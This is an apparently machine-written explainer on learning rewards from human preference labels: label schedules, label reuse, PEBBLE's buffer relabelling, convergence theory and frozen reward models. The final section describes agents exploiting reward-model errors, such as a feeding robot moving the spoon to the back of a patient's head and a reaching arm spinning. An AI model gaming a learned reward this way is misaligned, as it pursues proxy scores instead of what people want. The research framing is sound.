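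Debugging is easier too, because events happen in a known order. A builder can stop after any step and check how the latest labels changed the rewards before the agent trains on them. A synchronous program also has fewer connections to get wrong, because it can use a single copy of the reward network. In Rahtz's reproduction of the 2017 system, the agent's process and the reward model's process each hold a copy, and the program has to keep copying new weights from one to the other. A synchronous program would not have prevented Rahtz's normalization bug, because it still has two training loops.

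In a synchronous loop, the labeller and the machine take turns, so each is idle while the other works. Idle machine time was cheap in 2017. Christiano and colleagues rented their machine for about $700 a month, or roughly a dollar an hour, so stopping it during all five hours of labelling would have added about $5 to the bill. The labelling itself cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, which made an idle labeller about seven times as expensive per hour as an idle machine. With half-hour iterations like those of 2018, it would not be sensible for a labeller to sit and wait for the next 13 pairs.

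The choice depends a good deal on who does the labelling and when. An asynchronous run needs people to label at the right times, because the agent keeps training whether or not they do. A synchronous run can wait for a single person with other things to do, but it takes longer because it pauses whenever that person is away, including overnight. Larger batches, as in the six-hour deliveries, make the schedule easier to keep, but the labels are more out of date.

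Even an asynchronous system does part of its work in sequence. Rahtz reports that using human labels to teach an agent to drive alongside other cars in Enduro took about two and a half hours. The first hour went on labelling 500 pairs from a random policy, and the next half hour on pretraining the reward model. Labelling and agent training overlapped only in the last hour. Labelling speed was the main bottleneck, and a repeat run that started from saved labels, with much less pretraining, took about half an hour.

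## How many human labels does the agent need per environment step?

The 2017 Atari agents received one human label for about every 9,000 steps. In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues also mention a much higher rate, "1 label per 10 RL timesteps", which is how fast the reward model trained on labels it already had.

### Collecting labels and reusing them

If people had supplied a new label every ten steps, a run of 50 million steps would have needed 5 million labels. At four seconds each, that would have taken 231 days of nonstop work. The contractors gave 5,500 labels per game, about six hours of work at that speed.

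The label rate counts each human judgment once, when it arrives, while the processing rate counts every time the reward model trains on a label. The 2017 reward model processed one label every ten steps and used each label about 900 times on average.

In the 2018 training loop of Ibarz and colleagues, the reward model processed one label per agent step, ten times the 2017 rate, but the number of human labels was only slightly higher than in 2017.

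| | 2017 Atari system | 2018 Atari loop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent steps | 50 million | 50 million |
| Human labels | 5,500 | 6,800 |
| Agent steps per human label | 9,100 | 7,400 |
| Labels processed per agent step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Labels processed in the whole run | 5 million | 50 million |
| Average uses of each label | 900 | 7,400 |

The table leaves out the reward model's training before the agent starts, which in the 2018 loop added another 800,000 labels, counting repeats.

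The claim that people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour comes from a different calculation. Each label compares two 25-step clips, so 6,800 labels cover 340,000 steps, or 0.68% of 50 million. Ibarz and colleagues write "at most" 340,000, presumably because randomly chosen clips can overlap. The same calculation for the 5,500 labels of 2017 gives 275,000 steps, or 0.55%.

### The total matters more than the rate

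Later systems have very different label rates. In Lee and colleagues' robotics benchmark, the off-policy method PEBBLE uses 50 to 200 labels every 20,000 steps on a walking task, or one label per 100 to 400 steps. This is a far higher rate than in Atari, although the whole run uses only 500 to 2,000 labels. The rate is high because the agent reuses stored experience and so needs far fewer steps.

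The rate is higher still for language models, where one complete answer counts as a step. In their largest experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels over two million episodes, or one per 33 answers.

There is no standard number of labels per step. The number of labels depends mostly on how hard it is to work out what people want, while the number of steps depends mostly on how hard it is for the agent to learn to do it. A task can easily be hard in one way and not the other.

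Ibarz and colleagues trained agents for 50 million steps with the full 6,800 labels, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. The smallest number is one label per 44,000 steps. The agent needed very few synthetic labels in Pong. More labels improved its performance in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert, provided it also had demonstrations. Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend.

Demonstrations could also replace some labels. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

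Christiano and colleagues thought there was little left to gain from reducing the number of labels. A day of computing cost them about $25, so halving the $36 spent on labels would have cut the total from $61 to $43. This argument depends on cheap labour, because labels from experts would make up most of the cost.

### Asking for more labels early

Both Atari systems collected many labels early in training and progressively fewer later, a schedule called label annealing. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start, but they also needed some labels later, when the agent would reach new situations.

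After the first 500 labels, the label rate followed this schedule:

label rate after T steps = k × 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

Here k is the starting rate. The rate falls to half of k after 5 million steps and to one eleventh after 50 million. Adding up the rate over time (integrating it) gives the number of labels collected by step T:

labels by step T = k × 5,000,000 × ln(1 + T / 5,000,000)

For the whole run, the logarithm is ln 11, or about 2.4, so the formula gives k × 12 million. This must equal the remaining 5,000 labels, so k is about 0.00042, a starting rate of one label per 2,400 steps. By the end, the rate falls to one per 26,000 steps. The first 5 million steps get about 1,450 labels and the last 5 million about 200. The first half of the run uses 75% of these labels (ln 6 / ln 11).

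The smooth curve is an approximation, because the software lowered the rate only once every 5 million steps. If the rate stayed constant in between, the ten blocks of the run had rates in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, and 78% of the labels came in the first half. This is nearly the same as the share under the smooth curve.

The rate at which people answer questions falls by a third between 5 and 10 million steps, and by 45% between 25 and 50 million. Christiano and colleagues' summary of the schedule, that the rate falls by about half when the number of steps doubles, is therefore true only late in the run.

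Annealing also makes the 3,000-label buffer less effective, though the buffer was supposed to give new labels enough weight. Labels arrive so slowly late in the run that, at the end of training, the oldest label in the buffer dates from around step 8 million, and half of the labels are from before step 22 million.

The 2018 loop used the same formula for the 6,300 labels after its first 500. An iteration of 100,000 steps gets about 52 new labels at the start of the run and about 5 at the end. Human annotators labelled every 12 iterations. At 750 labels an hour, their first session would have taken about 45 minutes and their last about 5 minutes.

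In the robotics tasks, the labels after the first 175 came at a rate of 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000). Read literally, this means one label per step at the start, which would use up the remaining 525 labels almost at once, so it must be a relative rate, as in the Atari formula. The rate halves after 2 million steps, compared with 5 million in Atari.

### Frames or steps?

The 2017 paper gives the length of its Atari runs in "timesteps" but the label schedule in "frames". These differ because the agent picks an action only once every four frames, so a run of 50 million timesteps lasts 200 million frames.

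If T in the schedule counts frames, the labels come even earlier. In that case, the rate falls from one label per 930 steps to one per 38,000, and 82% of the labels are used by halfway through training.

T probably counts steps, as the calculations above assume. Ibarz and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper, give the same formula and specify that T is the number of agent steps. Anyone reimplementing the 2017 system should still check which unit their code uses, because the initial label rate differs by a factor of 2.6 between the two units.

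### A schedule for language models

Ziegler and colleagues also collected labels faster at the start. They set a target for the number of labels they wanted before the n-th episode:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N is the final number of labels, and 2,000,000 is the number of episodes. Halfway through training, the squared term is 1/4, so 75% of the remaining N − N₀ labels should have been collected, the same share as in Atari. If N₀ equals N, all the labels are collected before training and the reward model stays frozen.

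The two schedules still have different shapes. Ziegler and colleagues' label rate starts at twice its average and falls linearly to zero. The Atari rate starts at about four times its average, drops quickly, and then levels off well above zero.

| Share of the run completed | Labels used, Atari schedule | Labels used, language-model schedule | Labels used, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 19% | 10% |
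| 25% | 52% | 44% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 75% | 89% | 94% | 75% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 90% |

The percentages exclude labels collected before training. The Atari schedule collects 4% of its labels in the last tenth of the run, and the language-model schedule collects 1%. If an agent finds a way to exploit the reward model late in training, the Atari schedule leaves more labels for correcting the reward model.

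### Do other schedules work better?

Saving labels for later in training may also make sense, because early clips mostly show an incompetent agent. Learning which of two bad clips is slightly better may not help much once the agent is good.

Lee and colleagues compared three schedules for PEBBLE with the same total number of synthetic labels. One used the same number in every session, one started with twice as many and decreased, and one started with half as many and increased. Over ten runs each, neither the decreasing nor the increasing schedule gave a big gain on most tasks. The researchers concluded that the constant schedule worked better than either.

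This was a milder test than the Atari schedule would have been, because the Atari label rate starts at four times its average. It's also unclear how quickly the sessions shrank. Lee and colleagues give the decreasing schedule as T / (t + T), where t is the current step and T is the length of an episode. With episodes of 1,000 steps and sessions 20,000 steps apart, the second session would get only about a twentieth as many labels as a session at step 0. If the first session were only doubled, a schedule that shrank this fast could not use up the same total number of labels.

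A constant schedule can also use all its labels early in training. On the walking task, PEBBLE uses up its labels in ten sessions, or about 200,000 steps. If the agent trains for longer, the reward model stays frozen for the rest of the run. Comparing schedules then means comparing ways to divide the labels within the early part of training.

The newest test used ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of comparisons. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) introduced R4, a method that holds frequent feedback sessions at first and fewer later. They expected early feedback to reduce the influence of the reward model's random starting weights, and the longer gaps later to give the agent time to adapt to each new reward model, so that its clips would be more informative at the next session.

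The schedule's benefit was small. Kharyal and colleagues removed the schedule, and also R4's way of choosing clips, in three simulated tasks. In two of them, R4 did about as well without either. They also gave their schedule to the older methods in their comparison, including PEBBLE, and these did no better, and sometimes worse, than with a constant schedule. This test puts the schedule at some disadvantage, because the older methods' other settings were chosen for constant feedback.

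A better starting point for the reward model may matter more than the labeling schedule. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) starts from a reward model already trained on related tasks. In runs of 500,000 steps, this method needed only about 100 labels under each of several schedules, while PEBBLE did not come close to the same performance even with 1,000. This fits the usual argument that an untrained reward model needs early labels to become usable, since a pretrained one is usable sooner.

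The best schedule may also depend on how often the task gives a reward. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studied which states in a dataset to label with rewards. When rewards were rare, choosing more of the first states at random improved early performance, because the labels were then more likely to include the ends of episodes. When rewards were common, random selection left fewer labels for more informative states. The study labeled single states with reward values instead of comparing clips, so the result may not carry over to the systems here.

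Much recent work keeps the labelling schedule constant and tries to choose better questions. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for robot arms, collects a fixed number of labels at fixed intervals and picks pairs of clips whose movements are easy to tell apart. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) collects the questions in batches, chosen so that the answers together reveal as much as possible about the reward. Several people can then answer at the same time, which suits labellers better than one question every few seconds.

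*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant labeling rate for language models. The program collects 64 simulated human choices, updates the language model and the reward model, and repeats. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the best version matched a language model trained against a frozen reward model on 200,000. That version also chose which answers to compare by how uncertain the reward model was about them, so the gain can't be attributed to the constant rate alone. The researchers did not compare constant and declining rates.

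The evidence for label annealing is weak. The robotics comparisons suggest that a constant schedule is a sensible default for off-policy agents with simulated feedback. Early labels may matter more for the 2017 agents, which were on-policy and discarded their experience after learning from it. PEBBLE can recompute the rewards of its old experience when better labels arrive.

### How often to reuse each label

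The number of labels the reward model processes per agent step also matters, and in an asynchronous system it depends on the relative speeds of the agent and the reward model. The 2017 reward model processed one label per ten agent steps. The agent took nearly 600 steps a second, so the reward model processed almost 60 labels a second. If only the agent had run twice as fast, the reward model would have processed the same number of labels per second but only one per twenty agent steps.

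If the label rate is too low, the reward model learns too little from new labels. The 2017 reward model made a pass through its buffer every 30,000 steps, so it used a label that arrived halfway through the run about 800 times before the end. At one label per 1,000 steps, each pass would have taken 3 million steps, and it would have used the same label only about eight times. By then, many of the agent's mistakes that the label could have corrected would have been millions of steps old.

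If the rate is too high, the reward model overfits its labels. It then predicts the training labels very well but scores new behaviour unreliably.

To detect this, Christiano and colleagues held back 1/e of the labels, or about 37%, from each network. This fraction probably comes from how they built the ensemble. When each network draws as many labels as there are in total, with replacement, it misses about 37% of them, and these can serve as its test set.

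The adjustable penalty on large weights guards against both problems. If the loss on the held-back labels is far above the training loss, that is a sign of memorization, so the penalty increases. A very small gap suggests that the penalty is keeping the reward model from learning all it could, so the penalty decreases. In the 2018 version, each training step changed the penalty by a tenth of a percent, so it could grow about 500-fold over the 6,250 batches of one iteration.

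Ibarz and colleagues also penalized large predicted rewards, which discouraged the reward model from giving extreme scores based on a few labels. Together, these measures may explain why their reward model worked despite using each label thousands of times.

To reduce the effect of mistaken labels, Lee and colleagues changed the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, which helped only marginally. They describe this as following the Atari papers, but the Atari systems adjusted the reward model's predicted probability instead, which limits the loss from a misclick to about 3. With Lee and colleagues' method, a misclick still produces a loss of about 9.5 when the reward model is confident enough to score the two clips 10 apart. Their weak result therefore isn't evidence against the Atari method.

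A reward model can be useful without fitting every label. In Enduro, the 2018 reward model's loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. The game awards points continuously for speed, so the synthetic labels often ranked one of two nearly identical clips higher for scoring a single point more. The reward model missed many of these differences but learned that crashes are bad, and the agent played well. More training on the same labels might have lowered the loss without improving the agent.

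Larger, pretrained reward models can be trained with far less repetition. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs for a single epoch to avoid overfitting and restarted from the pretrained language model at each of the 19 later updates, so no version of the reward model trained on the same label twice. In the basic online method of Asghari and colleagues, the program updates the reward model once on each batch of 64 choices, then moves on to new prompts. Each label is used once, so the processing rate equals the label rate.

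## How does a changing reward affect what the agent learns?

Each time the reward model trains on new labels, it may change the reward for behaviour that the agent has already learned about. Researchers call such a reward non-stationary. Suppose a robot has spent 100,000 steps learning to hop when new labels show that people would rather see it walk. The rewards in its stored experience came from the old reward model, and its estimates of how much reward hopping will bring are based on that model too. Updating the stored rewards does not by itself correct those estimates.

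### Old rewards and old values

Suppose the robot chooses hopping or walking at the start and then continues with it indefinitely. The reward model gives 1 per step for hopping and 0.5 for walking. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so hopping is worth 10 and walking 5. If the reward model then trains on new labels and starts giving hopping 0, the value of hopping should fall from 10 to 0.

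A Q-learning agent moves its estimate for hopping towards

target = reward + 0.9 × estimated value of the next state

The robot is still hopping in the next state, which the agent still values at 10. If the replay buffer holds the old reward, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. This equals the current estimate, so replaying the step never changes it. If 60% of the stored hopping steps have the old reward and the rest have the new one, the estimate settles at 6 and the robot keeps hopping.

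The critic, which estimates value, lags behind the reward model. Even with the correct reward in every stored step, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which removes only a tenth of the error, because the value of the next state still comes from the old reward. If each update moves the estimate all the way to its target, the estimate goes from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.3, and takes seven updates to fall below the value of 5 for walking.

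With the more usual discount of 0.99, each update removes only 1% of the error, so halving it takes 69 updates. The lag is shorter if each target includes several steps of fresh reward before adding the old estimate. With five such steps and a discount of 0.9, the estimate for hopping drops to 5.9 and then to 3.5, so the robot switches to walking after two updates instead of seven.

Deep Q-learning further delays the agent's adjustment to a changed reward. It estimates the value of the next state with an older copy of the network, called the target network, to keep learning stable. Ibarz and colleagues refreshed this copy every 8,000 steps, or about 12 times in each iteration of 100,000 steps. They used a discount of 0.99 and included at most three steps of fresh reward in each target, so each refresh would shrink an error in long-run value to no less than 0.99³, or about 97%, of its previous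 size. At most about 30% of the error would therefore disappear before the reward model changed again.

That is a worst case, in which the behaviour never ends and its reward changes completely. In the 2018 loop, each iteration added an average of 13 labels to a buffer of thousands, so the reward probably changed little each time. An error that raises the value of every option equally is also harmless, because the agent only compares options.

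Ibarz and colleagues tested whether the changing reward hindered learning by freezing the finished reward model from a successful run and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than the agents trained while the reward model was changing. The test slightly favours the changing reward, because some of the new agents lost points by exploiting errors in the frozen model. Still, if the changing reward had seriously hindered learning, freezing it should have helped in at least one game.

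### Learning only from fresh experience

The simplest way to avoid training on outdated rewards is to discard old experience. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods partly because they had worked in imitation learning, where the reward also changes during training. Their Atari agent learned from 80 steps at a time (five from each of 16 copies of the game), then discarded them. A reward from an outdated reward model could therefore directly affect only one update. The critic's value estimates still lagged behind changes in the reward model, but their training targets included up to five steps of new rewards.

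New experience helps an agent adapt to a changed reward only if the agent tries different actions. A policy usually becomes less random as it learns, because it settles on actions that have led to high reward. If a robot hops 99.9% of the time, it collects almost no evidence that walking now gets more reward.

In the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far each update can change the policy. TRPO relies on this limit to stop the policy from settling too early, but they worried that it would not be enough with a changing reward. They therefore added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting randomly, which was the only TRPO setting they adjusted. Its weight was 0.01, or 0.001 for the swimmer, while the predicted rewards had a standard deviation of 1. They did not report results without the bonus, so it's unclear how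 much it helped.

### Recomputing the rewards

Throwing old experience away wastes information that is still correct and forces the robot to collect more. A stored step records what the robot did and what happened next, and new labels don't change either. Only the reward is out of date, and the current reward model can recompute it.

Ibarz and colleagues used the reward model to rescore each batch of steps when the agent drew it from its buffer, which held a million steps of experience. The agent drew 32 steps after every four steps of play, so the reward model had to score at least 800,000 steps per iteration. Rescoring the whole buffer once per iteration would have taken about as much computation.

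After the reward model changes, the old reward can still affect which steps the agent replays. The 2018 agent replayed steps more often if it had predicted their value badly, but it updated this priority only when it stored or replayed a step. If a new reward model changes the reward of a low-priority step, the agent may not replay that step for a long time.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, relabelled the whole buffer after each reward-model update instead. PEBBLE trains its agent with SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm that learns a Q-function and a policy together and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. The method has two timing parameters: K, the time between feedback sessions, and M, the number of comparisons in each session. It works as follows:

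1. The agent explores without any labels. Its reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in the buffer, so it seeks out unfamiliar states. (This small k is unrelated to K.)
2. Software picks M pairs of clips, and a teacher labels them.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.
4. The new reward model relabels every step in the replay buffer.
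5. The agent acts and learns for K iterations with the reward model fixed. Each new step goes into the buffer with its predicted reward.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the labels run out, after which the agent trains on with the last reward model.

The reward changes most after step 1, when the agent stops earning reward for novelty. Relabelling the exploration data makes it usable for the real task. The agent keeps the buffer and policy from the exploration phase but not the Q-function, so the critic doesn't start with values learned from the novelty reward.

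The timing differed a lot between tasks. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Simulated tasks | Steps between sessions (K) | Labels per session (M) | Total labels | Labels run out after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 20,000 | 140 | 1,400 | 200,000 steps |
| Quadruped | 20,000 | 70 | 1,400 | 400,000 steps |
| Four easier robot-arm tasks | 2,400 | 64 | up to 10,000 | 375,000 steps |
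| Two harder robot-arm tasks | 4,800 | 128 | up to 50,000 | 1.9 million steps |

Relabelling the whole buffer takes little compute on this schedule. PEBBLE's agent draws 1,024 steps per update in the locomotion tasks. If it makes one update per step of play, as is usual for SAC, it draws about 20 million steps between two sessions. Relabelling a buffer of 200,000 steps once takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to recalculate the reward at every draw. In an asynchronous system, relabelling would take more compute than recalculating at every draw, because the reward model changes constantly and the buffer would soon need relabelling again. Recalculating at every draw works on either schedule.

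### How well PEBBLE worked

With 1,400 labels from a program that knew the true reward, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in all three locomotion tasks. The comparison method, Preference PPO, reimplemented the 2017 method with PPO as the learning algorithm. It could not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on the six robot-arm tasks.

Lee and colleagues also did some of the labelling themselves. A Hopper robot learned to backflip from 50 labels, compared with 900 in the 2017 work. In both cases, the evidence for the backflip is a video.

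These results don't show how much of the gain came from handling the changing reward better. PEBBLE also differed from Preference PPO in its exploration phase, clip selection and learning algorithm, and adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO improved it on two of the three locomotion tasks. The later *B-Pref* benchmark used the same exploration phase and clip selection for both methods, and PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks. But PEBBLE uses SAC, which usually needs less experience than PPO even with a fixed reward, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling either.

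The most direct evidence comes from an ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time) on the Quadruped walking task. With 1,400 labels and ten runs per version, relabelling alone significantly improved performance over using the old rewards. Adding the exploration phase sped up learning further and raised final performance. Without relabelling, the agent keeps learning from outdated rewards as long as the steps that carry them stay in the buffer, even after the labels run out and the reward model stops changing.

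This is good evidence that old rewards harm learning, though only on one task. The experiment didn't test a smaller buffer, which would also remove old rewards, so it doesn't show that relabelling is the best remedy.

### Keeping the scale steady

Because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, it can drift as the reward model trains. If the reward of every step rises by 0.1, the predicted preferences stay the same. But with a discount of 0.99, the value of every state rises by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, and the critic has to relearn its estimates. Normalizing the reward to a mean of zero prevents this.

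The zero point matters even more if an agent can end an episode early. A positive reward for every step then favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short ones. The 2017 and 2018 systems avoided this because their designers hid the ends of episodes from the agents.

Ibarz and colleagues found that the scale of the reward was "important for the stability of training". They tried learning algorithms that should have been less sensitive to scale, but could not get them to train stably. Training also became unstable when they shared weights between the reward model and the policy, or copied the policy's weights into the reward model. Sharing weights probably destabilized training because each policy update also changed the reward.

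PEBBLE bounds the output of each reward network between −1 and 1, so no single step's reward can change by more than 2. The average and the spread can still drift within those limits. None of these techniques helps when the ranking changes. In the hopping example, the agent has to learn new values however the rewards are scaled.

### Preference learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems often get their preference labels from a machine, but they handle the changing reward much as earlier systems did. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a DQN agent that learns from a language model's preferences. After each reward-model update, the agent relabels its whole buffer with the new rewards, as PEBBLE does. Before the first preference labels arrive, it trains on an arbitrary stand-in reward to fill the buffer.

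*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to rank pairs and groups of scenes from a simulated robot arm. It then alternates between training the reward model and training a SAC agent. A ranked group gives the reward model more information per question, but it doesn't change the timing problem. *RLAF* (2025) lets the user choose the timing. A rule-based checker compares the agent's attempts, and the reward function either learns from one initial set of comparisons and stays fixed or keeps learning as the policy improves.

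Rewards can also change because people change their standards. Someone who gives the agent numerical ratings in real time may be generous early on and stricter later. Relabelling the buffer doesn't help, because the ratings themselves are inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts the ratings into comparisons, but only between clips from the same short stretch of time, when the person's standards were probably stable. It treats two clips as tied if their ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range.

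### Two time scales

Other researchers have studied when joint training can be proved to converge. Their proofs usually require one learner to update more slowly than the other.

Suppose the correct value of hopping drifts by 0.01 per update, and each update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the correct value. The gap then settles at 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. Halving the drift rate halves the gap. In a two-time-scale proof, the slow learner's steps shrink faster than the fast learner's, so the gap goes to zero. Eventually, the fast learner behaves as if the slow one were fixed, while the slow learner behaves as if the fast one had already converged.

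*Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general convergence result for a fast learner and a slow learner that train together. It assumes that the fast learner has exactly one stable end point for each setting of the slow learner, and that the slow learner also has exactly one.

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows how the reward model's speed affects both learners. The policy and the reward model take turns updating for N iterations, and the reward model's step size is proportional to 1 / N^σ, where σ is between 0 and 1. With N = 10,000 and constants ignored, σ = 1/2 gives error bounds of about 0.01 for both. At σ = 3/4, the policy follows the reward model more closely, with a bound ten times smaller, but the reward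 model moves so slowly that its own bound rises to 0.1. At σ = 1/4, the reward model moves too fast, and both bounds are 0.1.

This theorem covers training with a fixed dataset of preference labels, so it doesn't describe the 2017 loop. The reward model depends on the current policy only because it also learns to score demonstrations above the policy's own samples. Li and colleagues point out that without the demonstrations, the problem splits into ordinary reward modelling followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

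### A theorem about the full loop

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accounts for the previously omitted fact that the policy determines which clips people label. It treats training as a bilevel problem, with one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a given reward model. The outer problem is to find the reward model that best predicts people's preferences between clips of that policy.

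The A-PARL algorithm takes K policy steps and then one reward step, and repeats this T times. To calculate the reward step, it estimates how the best policy would shift if the reward model changed slightly. PEBBLE and the 2017 system leave out this estimate and treat the labelled clips as given.

The theorem concerns the slope (gradient) of the outer objective, which is zero when no small change to the reward model would improve it:

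average squared slope over T reward steps ≤ C / T

Here C is a constant, so ten times as many reward steps reduce the bound tenfold. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The slope of the outer objective changes smoothly as the policy changes.
- The reward is bounded and changes smoothly with the reward model's weights.
- The policy's action probabilities, and the first and second derivatives of their logarithms, change smoothly with the policy's weights.
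- For every reward model there is a single best policy. Away from it, the policy's performance always has a slope, which is steeper the further the performance is from the best. The curvature (the second derivative) is never zero in any direction.

The proof also assumes exact slopes and curvatures, while real systems estimate them from samples.

Deep networks break the fourth assumption. Swapping two hidden units and their connections gives different weights but the same policy, so the best weights are never unique. In a network with ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the policy unchanged, so there are directions with no curvature. A table of action scores has the same problem if a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The condition on slopes fails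 too. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the slope is zero for an agent that never finds a reward, even though its policy is far from the best one.

The smoothness assumptions are less of a problem. Smooth units can replace ReLUs, whose slope changes abruptly, and it is easy to bound the reward, as PEBBLE does. The exact curvatures are impractical to compute, however, because a policy with a million weights has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries.

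The theorem also requires more policy training for each successive reward step. Its bound has the form that results when K grows by one with every reward step, so 1,000 reward steps require about 500,000 policy steps. This follows the two-time-scale idea, with the reward model moving ever more slowly relative to the policy. With a fixed K, the same argument leaves an error that never goes away. The guarantee covers only the slope, so the reward model could still end up in a poor local optimum.

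In simulated tests, A-PARL beat PEBBLE on a walking task and two robot-arm tasks, with up to 63% fewer samples. This is evidence that the extra term in the reward step helps, but it doesn't support the theorem because the test systems did not meet its assumptions.

One objection to the extra term in A-PARL is that it can steer the agent towards behaviour that makes comparisons easy to predict, which isn't necessarily behaviour that people like. The outer objective improves when the reward model predicts preferences more accurately, but it also improves when the policy produces clips that are easier to compare.

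Later theory has relaxed some of the requirements. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the number of samples needed instead of assuming exact gradients. That number grows with the inverse cube of the error, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) adds an entropy bonus to the inner problem and tests its method on the Walker and Cheetah tasks.

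An entropy bonus makes the best policy change gradually with the reward. Without it, if one of two actions earns 0.01 more, the best policy always picks it, and a tiny change in the reward can reverse the choice completely. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the best policy picks that action 52.5% of the time, and reversing the gap only lowers this to 47.5%. Christiano and colleagues added their bonus to encourage exploration, but it also has this effect.

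Most of these agents also have a critic, so in practice there are three learning speeds. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that earlier two-time-scale work already covered actor-critic methods. For the theory to fit the whole system, the critic should learn fastest, then the policy, and the reward model slowest. PEBBLE doesn't clearly meet this condition while it is collecting labels. Its target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at every second update. With one update per step, only about 40% of an error in the critic's long-run value estimate would disappear in the 20,000 steps between labelling sessions.

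Later in training, the label schedule makes the reward model change more slowly than the critic and the policy. PEBBLE's reward model stops changing when the labels run out, which gives the critic and the policy time to adjust to it. Label annealing has a similar effect because new labels arrive more and more slowly. Language-model systems that update the reward model at every policy step lack this difference in speed and can become unstable.

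## What happens when the reward model falls behind or is frozen?

A frozen reward model gives the agent a steady goal, but as the agent changes, it reaches situations that nobody has labelled, where the reward model's scores are guesses. Some of those guesses are too high, and training makes the agent do more of whatever scores highest.

### How training finds the errors

Suppose a reward model correctly scores an agent's familiar behaviour at 2. The agent could also try 100 unfamiliar behaviours that are all worth 0, but the model's scores for these have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 on average, so an agent that maximizes predicted reward will usually drop the good behaviour for a worthless one, even though the reward model doesn't overestimate rewards on average.

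Errors can also be systematic. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In almost all the labelled recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, and in those recordings the rules "closer to the mouth is better" and "further back is better" fit the labels equally well. The reward model learned the second rule. It therefore scored positions behind the mouth higher than the mouth itself, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

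Tien and colleagues trained reward models for three such tasks on 52,326 synthetic comparisons each, froze them, and trained new agents on the frozen models. For comparison, they trained other agents on the true reward.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching an itch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Predicted reward, agent trained on the learned reward | 45 | 277 | 17 |
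| Predicted reward, agent trained on the true reward | 3 | 124 | 10 |
| Success rate, agent trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, agent trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

The reward models scored the failing agents above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards rather than the reinforcement learning. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it. The reward model had learned that a folded arm is worse than reaching the target, but joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, which had no examples of an arm spinning that fast.

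High test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training comparisons. The data is also more limited than it looks, since the 52,326 comparisons probably cover only 324 recordings, which can form exactly that many pairs.

The problem can sometimes be reduced without fresh labels. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, but a penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

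Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this problem an error-regret mismatch. The reward model has a low error on its data but produces a policy far worse than the best one. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the change in behaviour during policy training. Suppose one step in 1,000 of the labelled data shows some odd behaviour, and the reward model scores it 10 too high. If the other scores are right, the average error is only 0.01. But a policy that always repeats the odd behaviour gets a reward that is 10 too high at every step.

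A bound by Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, shows how such errors add up:

average error in estimated value ≤ ε / (1 − discount factor) + α

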